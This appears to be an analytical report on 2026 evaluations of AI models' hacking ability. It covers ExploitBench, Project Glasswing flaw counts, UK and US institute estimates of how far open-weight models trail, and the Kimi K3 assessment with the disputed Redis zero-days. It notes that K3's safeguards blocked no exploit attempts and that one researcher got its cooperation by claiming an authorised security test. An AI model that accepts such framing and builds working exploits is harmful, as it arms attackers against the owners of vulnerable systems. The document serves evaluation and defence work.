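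Earlier benchmarks often stopped at a proof of concept, such as an input that makes the program crash. Lee and Brumley divided the rest of the work into 16 abilities and arranged them as a ladder. On the lowest steps, the model only has to reach and trigger the flaw. Next it has to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, which limits the damage a flaw can do, and then escape the sandbox. The top step is arbitrary code execution, which in a browser is roughly equivalent to taking over a tab. Software checks every step and changes the memory layout between checks so that a model can't pass by hard-coding an answer.

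Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported that every model tested could trigger the flaws, so a benchmark that stopped there would have shown little difference between them. The models differed far more at the harder stages of developing an exploit. In Lee and Brumley's main set-up, Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none, though GPT-5.5 came close on one.

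The scaffold still made some difference. GPT-5.5 fully succeeded on that one flaw when it used its developer's own command-line tool. Cheng and colleagues, citing the public leaderboard, reported that the only other model to succeed did so on two flaws, also with a proprietary scaffold. Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 when they added a second set of three attempts per flaw, in which the scaffold encouraged a model to continue if it stopped early. But all models had the same tools and 300-turn limit in the main set-up, so poor scaffolding can't easily explain a difference of 18 to zero.

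ExploitGym, from a team led by several universities, covers 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview built a working attack from the intended flaw on 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It stood out less on the Linux kernel, where one other model could also frequently exploit flaws.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests on both benchmarks. For ExploitBench, it provided full transcripts, and Lee and Brumley checked the results. This makes the results considerably more credible than an unsupported claim, but outsiders could not rerun the tests without access to the model.

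### Disputes over the number of flaws

ExploitBench does not show whether Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws, and in April sceptics had good reason to doubt that it was. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the public CVE database a week after the launch. Anthropic's name appeared in 75 records, but 35 of those described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or related products. The other 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators, and only one, the FreeBSD flaw, was explicitly linked to Project Glasswing. VulnCheck acknowledged that most findings were still under embargo, so the low count was more a reason to withhold judgement than evidence that the claims were false.

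Anthropic gave a fuller account on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), reporting that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software. They judged 90.6% of these to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Maintainers had fixed 75 flaws.

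These numbers did not satisfy Schneier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was still withholding details. AISLE's experiments with small models, which he had cited earlier, supported part of this view, because the models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when someone selected the code for them.

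In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch and found 202 fixed flaws, although Anthropic's dashboard gave the number as 421. Where both Claude and the maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. At launch, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, a small sample that gave too favourable an impression.

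By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629, and the findings had led to 230 CVE records. Most of the backlog exists because too few people are available to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic's models have clearly found thousands of real flaws, but the dashboard combines results from all Claude models, so readers can't tell how many Mythos Preview found.

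It is also unclear how many of those flaws an older model would have found with the same effort. Epoch AI found that the number of severe flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing brought both a new model and a surge in spending, and either could explain the rise.

Results varied between projects. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed those scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises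 fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

### What the low estimate changed

The apparent parity with GPT-5.5 weakened the public case for keeping Mythos Preview restricted, because withholding it would protect nobody if a generally available model was just as dangerous. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had publicised the danger in a video soon after the launch, considered the objection in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and was "50/50" on it. Epoch AI also reported a related argument from sceptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 had been released without causing a catastrophe.

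Even if the two models were equally capable, that argument overlooked a difference in safeguards. As Axios pointed out, OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. The release of a guarded model is weak evidence of what would happen if an equally capable one came out without comparable safeguards. The same low estimate could also support more urgent action, and Axios used it that way, warning that defenders had less time than they had thought.

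There is no sign that the low estimate changed an official decision. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the Trump administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations, so at that point it wanted tighter limits than Anthropic did. Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations on 2 June, after working for several weeks with its partners and the US government. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still restricting access because it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" adequate safeguards.

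A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the model had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, while a small group of defenders got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed. The change came surprisingly soon after the statement of 2 June. Competition from GPT-5.5 may have played a part, but Anthropic had planned since April to release such a model once it had safeguards, and it has not mentioned the comparison in any of its public explanations. The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to both models. By October Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified.

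The mix-up over versions would matter more if a government had to approve models before release, an idea the White House was reportedly considering in May. AISI's first test, done before deployment, measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received, so an official relying on it would have seen results from a model that never finished Cooling Tower.

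## The UK estimate of how far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders with access to the model can look for flaws and fix them until an open model catches up. After that, anyone can use the ability without the developer's safeguards. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, repeated AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare". If AISI underestimated the open models, defenders have less time than they think.

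The lag between release dates, even when estimated accurately, isn't exactly the time defenders have to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of withholding open-weight models, distinguishes the lag from the time attackers need to get an adequate substitute "through any channel". An attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one, and a defender without access to the closed model gets no head start.

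### How AISI measured the lag

AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI chose these from a full suite of 96 to allow comparison with older models. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged the success rates.

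The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed.

AISI then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between their release dates. This method is coarse because there are few closed models to match. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open model from June 2026 is seven months behind if it matches Opus 4.5 and four months behind if it matches Opus 4.6, so a modest change in score can move the estimate by three months.

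### Results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI chose two candidates for the most capable open-weight model, both from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
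| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the closed models at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest level has only eight tasks. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The headline range of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on two different tests, so it isn't a margin of error around a single estimate. Readers could easily mistake it for one when news coverage, such as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), reports only that the best open models were four to seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the cyber range falls outside those figures, because it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed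 model even then.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed comes mainly from the short tasks. GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on the cyber range is within the old estimate of 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ greatly between models. At advertised prices, a full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so real costs may differ.

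An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs on the range for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls. Still, a comparison at equal cost would probably favour the open models more than AISI's comparison at equal tokens did.

### What "slightly" rests on

AISI acknowledges that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the open models' maximum ability, because it did not try elicitation or optimisation specific to them. It gives no measurement to support "slightly", and it could hardly measure the shortfall without trying that elicitation.

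AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original cap, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The smaller budget therefore probably didn't distort the ranking on short tasks. But the check did not cover the ranges, and a larger budget can't show how the models would have performed with a different scaffold, prompt or settings.

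A better scaffold can greatly improve the results of models in this family. The Chinese technology company Tencent tested them on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws, using its own system of cooperating agents. According to Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks in Tencent's system but 68.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent from Anthropic. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 added only 0.8 points, though the benchmark's faulty tasks leave little room for improvement at that level. Tencent did not report results for a closed model in the same system, so this doesn't show that open models gain more from good scaffolding than closed ones do.

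It is unclear whether AISI's setup suited the closed models better. AISI does not describe its scaffold in the comparison or report tuning it for any model. It has tested leading models since 2023, and the most capable have always been closed, so its tools and prompts may have developed around closed models, though this is only a suspicion. Giving every model the same scaffold would not remove the problem. Dhakal and colleagues found that even switching between ordinary coding agents changed GPT-5's score considerably.

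Some security practitioners have the impression, from use rather than controlled tests, that GLM-5.2 is better at their work than Opus 4.6 but deteriorates quickly when its context gets long. If it does deteriorate this way, AISI's range put it at a disadvantage, because a long attack produces a long history. A scaffold that condensed the history might then help GLM-5.2 more than it helped Opus.

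Clark interpreted the larger gap on the range differently in Import AI, suggesting that open models generalise less well than they appear to. This can't be settled with AISI's data, since the institute says it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

Further training is another form of elicitation. Anyone can do it with an open model's weights, whereas users of a closed model can do it only on the developer's terms. AISI did not report retraining either open model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. Semgrep's test of GLM-5.3 (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that cyber ability had grown faster than expected as the company scaled up this later stage of training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks.

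An attacker may lack Z.ai's data and skills, and OpenAI gained very little when it retrained gpt-oss for hacking. The loss from skipping this step could therefore be close to zero or quite large, so "slightly" is a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of four months. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

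CAISI combined results from several benchmarks using item response theory, a method developed for scoring human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Because all models are on one scale, CAISI can compare them even if they did not all take the same tests.

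GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models on both of the current cyber benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of exploit abilities shown | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, difficult capture-the-flag tasks solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI documented more steps than AISI to test the open model fairly. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out configuration errors. For the closed models, it switched off the safeguards that developers add around a model. All models kept their trained refusals, but GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI checked, so refusals are unlikely to explain its low score on that kind of task.

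The assessment also includes a rare measurement of how much model-specific elicitation can raise scores. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai on mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The gain came from a few lines about answer format. It may not carry over to hacking, but an error of this size would be consistent with AISI's "slightly".

The agreement between the two institutes makes a simple configuration error in AISI's tests less likely. It is weaker evidence about scaffolding, because CAISI ran its agentic tests with a simple general-purpose agent that comes with Inspect, AISI's own testing software, and did not try an agent built for GLM-5.2. If that kind of agent works poorly with the model, both institutes could have made the same mistake.

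Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reaches a similar ranking with its own tasks. It places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, often completing an early stage and then failing to carry the attack through. All three closed models did better, which supports the view that long attacks are a real weakness of GLM-5.2. However, GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the models AISI matched with GLM-5.2 on short tasks, had also solved none of the scenarios when Irregular tested it in February.

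### Tests that favour the open models

Several outside tests are more favourable to open models than the official ones, but none is a strong reason to rank GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.6.

In *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep tested how well models find a common web flaw in which an application shows one user's data to another because it never checks who is asking. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct. Opus 4.6 scored 37%, and newer Opus models scored 28%. A two-point difference in a single run on one type of flaw means little. The models also ran in different scaffolds, GLM-5.2 in a minimal agent and the Opus models in Claude Code.

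Testers can evidently underestimate closed models badly too. In Semgrep's tests, the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 20% in an ordinary coding agent and 61% in Semgrep's own system, which first lists the places in an application where the flaw could occur. Semgrep did not try GLM-5.2 in that system.

The comparison with the best tasks comes from Noah Lebovic, a security researcher who writes the blog Dual Use. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reported that an open model beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws in ten scenarios, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. Lebovic's team had found the flaws itself, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so no model could have memorised them.

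But the open model was GLM-5.1, because Lebovic published the comparison in April, nearly two months before GLM-5.2 came out. If the result is right, an open model overtook Opus 4.6 on these tasks about two months after Opus 4.6 came out, a much shorter lag than AISI estimated. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the lag is generally that short, and doing well on them doesn't guarantee doing well on a 32-step network attack. Lebovic also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1.

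A second post by Lebovic, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (2026), combines the results of two open models. V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but succeeded in different scenarios, and their combined score, counting the better result in each scenario, matched that of Opus 4.7. Lebovic acknowledges that this gave the pair two chances to Opus's one, but a full pass through the scenarios cost only $3.57 with V4-Pro, compared with $129.24 with Opus 4.7. AISI tested each model separately, so it could not have detected this gain, which is available to any attacker who can run both models.

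XBOW evaluated models between January and July, concentrating on the strongest in each price category, including GLM-5.2, according to its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026). CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* groups GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 and others as cheaper models that still perform strongly. The grouping is based partly on price, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 are equally capable.

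Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told CyberScoop that users can afford to give cheaper models more time, and that these models then "leapfrog the big frontier model". He added that this hadn't worked six months earlier, when an open model would get lost on a long task. Ziegler is an experienced practitioner, but CyberScoop reports no GLM-5.2 score to check his claim against. He was also comparing models at equal cost, while AISI compared them at equal token budgets.

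### Errors shared by all models and errors specific to open ones

Whether underelicitation changes the lag depends on which models it affects. Suppose each model's measured score equals its real ability minus an error caused by weak testing. AISI matches an open model to a closed one when

ability(open) − error(open) = ability(closed) − error(closed)

If both scores are too low by the same amount, AISI still matches the open model to the right closed model, and the estimated lag is correct. If the open model's score is too low by more, the open model is stronger than its match, and the true lag is shorter than the estimate. If the closed model's score is too low by more, the true lag is longer.

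AISI's check with 50 million tokens suggests that the error from a limited token budget mostly affects open-weight and closed models alike, but it can still be very large. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that measured how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model solves half the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. The same study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind closed models. That estimate holds only if GLM-5 would gain about as much from the larger budget. Weaker models often gain less, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did from Google's Naptime tools. If GLM-5 would also gain less, the real lag was longer.

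A scaffold that loses track of GLM-5.2's long histories, or a missed opportunity to retrain it, would be an error specific to open models. Such errors could affect the range result most. If better elicitation raised GLM-5.2 from the level of Opus 4.5 to that of Opus 4.6, its lag in that result would fall from almost seven months to four. The short-task estimate would be harder to change much, because the next large improvement came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 far below both.

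An error shared by all models still matters to defenders, because open models that arrive when expected can do more than their scores indicate. Defenders may be ready in time but prepared for weaker attacks than they will face.

### Later estimates of the lag

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If the lag held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November. Three months of the preparation time had passed when AISI published.

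GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's ability to find and fix flaws, cites a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. On that one kind of work, an open model had almost caught up in four months, which is at the short end of AISI's range.

Broader measures give longer lags. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Lbath and colleagues estimate a lag of about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0, using twelve security benchmarks. Their data go back to 2024, so the figure may partly reflect the slower catch-up that AISI measured in 2025. They also found that open models were about ten months behind the first system documented finding real flaws without human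 help. They treat that as an upper bound, because people may use a model this way before anyone reports it.

AISI judged in December 2026 that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held", after a Chinese open-weight model had matched a closed one from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*).

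## Kimi K3, the joint UK–US assessment and the Redis vulnerabilities

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. That gave the UK and US institutes eleven days to test the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it. On 23 July they published a joint assessment that placed K3 well behind the leading American models. In the same week, a security researcher announced that agents running on K3 had found 19 zero-days in Redis, a widely used database, and had built a working exploit for one of them in 27 minutes.

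Only a small part of the announcement is supported by public evidence, and that part concerns a kind of work the two institutes hardly tested. The announcement therefore does not prove that the institutes had badly underestimated K3, although it appears to.

Moonshot published the weights. The news digest *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes a 1.5-terabyte download and a licence that restricts some companies based on their revenue. The licence is unlikely to stop a criminal. The model's size is a bigger obstacle because few people own machines that can run it, though an attacker could rent them.

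### What the two institutes found

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
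|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

K3 was therefore better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and clearly worse than the best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests.

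UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", which they did not name. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, even Mythos Preview scored only 57.2% on ExploitBench, so the joint assessment probably used stronger models or a stronger set-up. The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint one. If the scores are roughly comparable, K3 was within ten points of GPT-5.5, a model from April that several commentators had called as good as Mythos Preview.

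GPT-5.5 also scored zero out of 41 for arbitrary code execution when the benchmark's creators ran it in their main set-up.

K3 averaged 17 steps on the range, one more than AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI matches each open model to a closed one with a similar score, and by that method K3 is about five months behind, within the institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months. The same result can be described as "significantly below the frontier" or "five months behind", which give readers very different impressions.

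UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one full completion that the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. This conclusion is about K3's own ability and doesn't depend on how far ahead the American models were. However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

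### The assessment's limits

UK AISI and CAISI said their results were preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. They ran only selected tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, so the two organisations presumably could not do the same with it.

The assessment's chart of overall cyber ability over time has the weakest support. CAISI normally combines results from several benchmarks, using the exam-scoring method it had applied to GLM-5.2, but K3's position on the chart is based on ExploitBench alone. Every other model's position is based on more tasks in more areas of hacking. The institutes disclosed this and gave K3 a wider margin of error. On the chart's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50%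 chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance.

A margin of error accounts for luck on 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is worse at browser exploits than at hacking in general. CAISI's earlier tests give some reason to suspect that open models are uneven in this way. GLM-5.2 scored 37% as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but 60% as high on capture-the-flag tasks. Its score relative to GPT-5.5, however, was about the same on both. An overall score based on ExploitBench alone could therefore exaggerate the gap between K3 and some closed models but not others.

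Another limit is that The Last Ones may make K3 look more dangerous than it is. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose.

The institutes also did not report looking for a scaffold that suited K3. Moonshot offers a system called Agent Swarm, which splits a task among many copies of the model and coordinates their results. It might not have helped on the range, where most steps depend on earlier ones, but the researcher who searched Redis for vulnerabilities used 32 agents in parallel.

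### The token-budget objection

Some security practitioners objected that the token limit had stopped K3 too early on the range. K3 uses many tokens to complete its work, so it could have reached the limit of 100 million while it was still making progress. AISI's limit also appears to include text that the model re-reads, and an agent usually re-reads its whole history before every action. AISI's own prices support this interpretation, because a full run with Opus cost about $85, or less than a dollar per million tokens. That is hard to explain unless most of those tokens were re-read text billed at a low price.

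A simple calculation shows why this would hurt a wordy model. Suppose that each action adds t tokens to the history and the agent re-reads everything each time. After n actions, it has used

total ≈ t × n² / 2

If each action adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reaches 100 million tokens after about 316 actions, having produced or read only about 630,000 tokens of new material. At 4,000 tokens per action, it reaches that total after about 224 actions, or 29% fewer. Real scaffolds often condense the history, so these numbers are only illustrative.

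Others replied that every model had the same token limit and that every leading model does better with more tokens. This is a good defence against the charge of unfair treatment, and it is consistent with AISI's earlier results on its ranges.

But the reply doesn't show that the gap would stay the same with a larger budget. The leading American models already averaged 28.5 steps out of 32, so they could gain at most 3.5 more, while K3 could gain up to 15. So a larger budget would probably have narrowed the measured gap. That would not prove that K3 was close to the American models in ability, since a harder range might separate them again.

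Knowing whether K3's nine unsuccessful runs were still advancing when they ended would settle the matter, but the assessment does not show this. AISI had checked a larger budget for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only on short tasks. The objection concerns the range, and it can't easily explain K3's zero on ExploitBench, which in its standard form limits turns rather than total tokens.

Money and the risk of being caught matter more to an attacker than a token limit. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, 22 independent runs would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hacked can spread those runs over many targets.

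### How officials and the press retold it

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST announced that they lagged behind American models "in performance, cost, security and adoption". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying "The report is clear that American AI dominates". K3 came ten months later, and much of the coverage of it had the same emphasis on who was ahead.

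Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, opened with K3's lag behind US models and wrote that the research challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. Shen also reported that the American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The gap is a reason to worry less about China overtaking the United States, but little reason to worry less about misuse, because the institutes had found that K3 could attack a small company despite trailing the best models.

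The Russian trade press was harsher. Antipov (2026) ran the headline *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика* ("17 out of 32. The 'Fable 5 killer' epically failed the virtual hacker's exam"). K3's early scores had been close to those of Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release model. The 17 out of 32 is the average point at which K3 stopped in a long attack, not an exam mark, and no AI model had completed that attack even once before April.

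TechInformed instead led with K3 completing the simulated attack. It still reported the important conditions, that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that K3 had been given initial access. Both headlines accurately describe the same ten runs.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* was the fullest of these accounts. Besides the gap in its headline, it reported the completed run, the safeguards that blocked nothing, and that the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test. This last detail matters for judging the practical danger, because the public can't use the American models in the condition that scored 28.5 steps, while K3 scored 17 steps and helped with everything it was asked to do. The article did not mention that K3's place on the trend chart came from one benchmark.

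The Decoder also suggested that distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, could explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 this way on Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would contain little about hacking, and a model trained on them could become good at coding without learning to build exploits. This explanation is plausible and fits K3's pattern of scores, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into training for exploits. The assessment contains no evidence about how Moonshot trained the model.

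In Congress, the missing safeguards got more attention than the gap. In a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna quoted the finding that K3's guardrails did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. He also asked why the White House had, according to public reporting, removed two of CAISI's leaders and blocked some of its reports on models. In Just Security, a former State Department official argued that the joint assessment showed how quickly the US government could test Chinese models when it had clear direction. The official had seen CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. According to the article, K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from AISI.

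Producing the results quickly was an achievement, because results can't influence a decision to publish a model's weights once the weights are out. There is no sign that these results influenced Moonshot's decision, and its release plan did not change.

### Nineteen zero-days in ninety minutes

Redis keeps data in a computer's working memory so that websites can fetch it quickly, and companies also use it to store login sessions and pass messages between programs. On 23 July, the day of the joint assessment, Redis published seven security releases after working exploits for its standard versions appeared online. The Stack reported that the researchers behind the exploits included Chaofan Shou, co-founder of the security company Fuzzland. The researchers said agents powered by K3 found 19 zero-days in 90 minutes and turned one into an exploit in 27 minutes. A day later, they said they could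 also break the newest of the seven releases.

According to *Open Model Offensive Cyber*, an analysis by the risk-management company Chaos Labs, Shou ran 32 agents in parallel and got K3 to cooperate by stating that the work was an authorised security test. That is consistent with the institutes' finding about the model's safeguards. He published exploits for four versions of Redis, but nobody had independently reproduced the results when Chaos Labs wrote its analysis.

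The exploits were less alarming than the headline number. Those for the three older versions required an attacker who already had access to the Redis server and permission to use some of its powerful commands, so they would not work on every reachable server. The one for version 8.8.0 was tailored to a freshly started server with a predictable memory layout. Both kinds of exploit used flaws related to ones Redis had already patched. Studying an old fix is a common way to find a similar mistake nearby, and it is easier than finding a new kind of flaw, but public records don't show whether K3 worked this way.

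Chaos Labs called this the first time a model behind the frontier had found zero-days in critical software. The claim is doubtful, since AISLE had already found bugs in the FreeBSD kernel with a small OpenAI model.

### Redis's reply

Redis responded on 27 July, the day the weights were due. In *Security update*, Means (2026) wrote for the company that the published material documented three distinct issues, one in Redis itself and two in RedisBloom, a component that comes with it. Other researchers, with no apparent link to Shou's group, had already reported all three through Redis's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Shou's group had not reported anything to the company. Redis had not seen a complete list of the other 16 issues or any technical details about them, and it promised to review any that appeared.

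Redis's reply is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because the company did not dispute that the three flaws were real or that the exploits worked. It sped up its fixes for two of the flaws. At the time, it was still preparing the open-source fix for the third, which may be why Shou's group could claim to break the newest version a day after its release.

If the company already knew about the flaws when K3 found them, they were not zero-days in the strict sense. This matters for judging Shou's announcement, but much less for judging K3's skill, because finding a flaw without seeing the private report is as hard as finding one nobody has reported.

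Duplicate reports had also become common by then. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes how three researchers independently reported the same flaw within two weeks, in a seldom-used feature of Valkey, a database that split off from Redis in 2024. Valkey had published five security advisories in its first 21 months, then seven in the first eight months of 2026. A duplicate report therefore suggests that other people, possibly using other models, could also find these flaws, but it isn't evidence that Shou's group copied anyone.

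Olson and colleagues also explained that Valkey was changing its definition of a vulnerability. It had counted even bugs that let a logged-in user crash the server, although such a user can often delete the data anyway. A count like "19 zero-days" depends heavily on such definitions. Without a list of the bugs, nobody can tell whether the missing 16 are serious flaws, harmless crashes or false alarms.

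### What the Redis flaws say about the assessment

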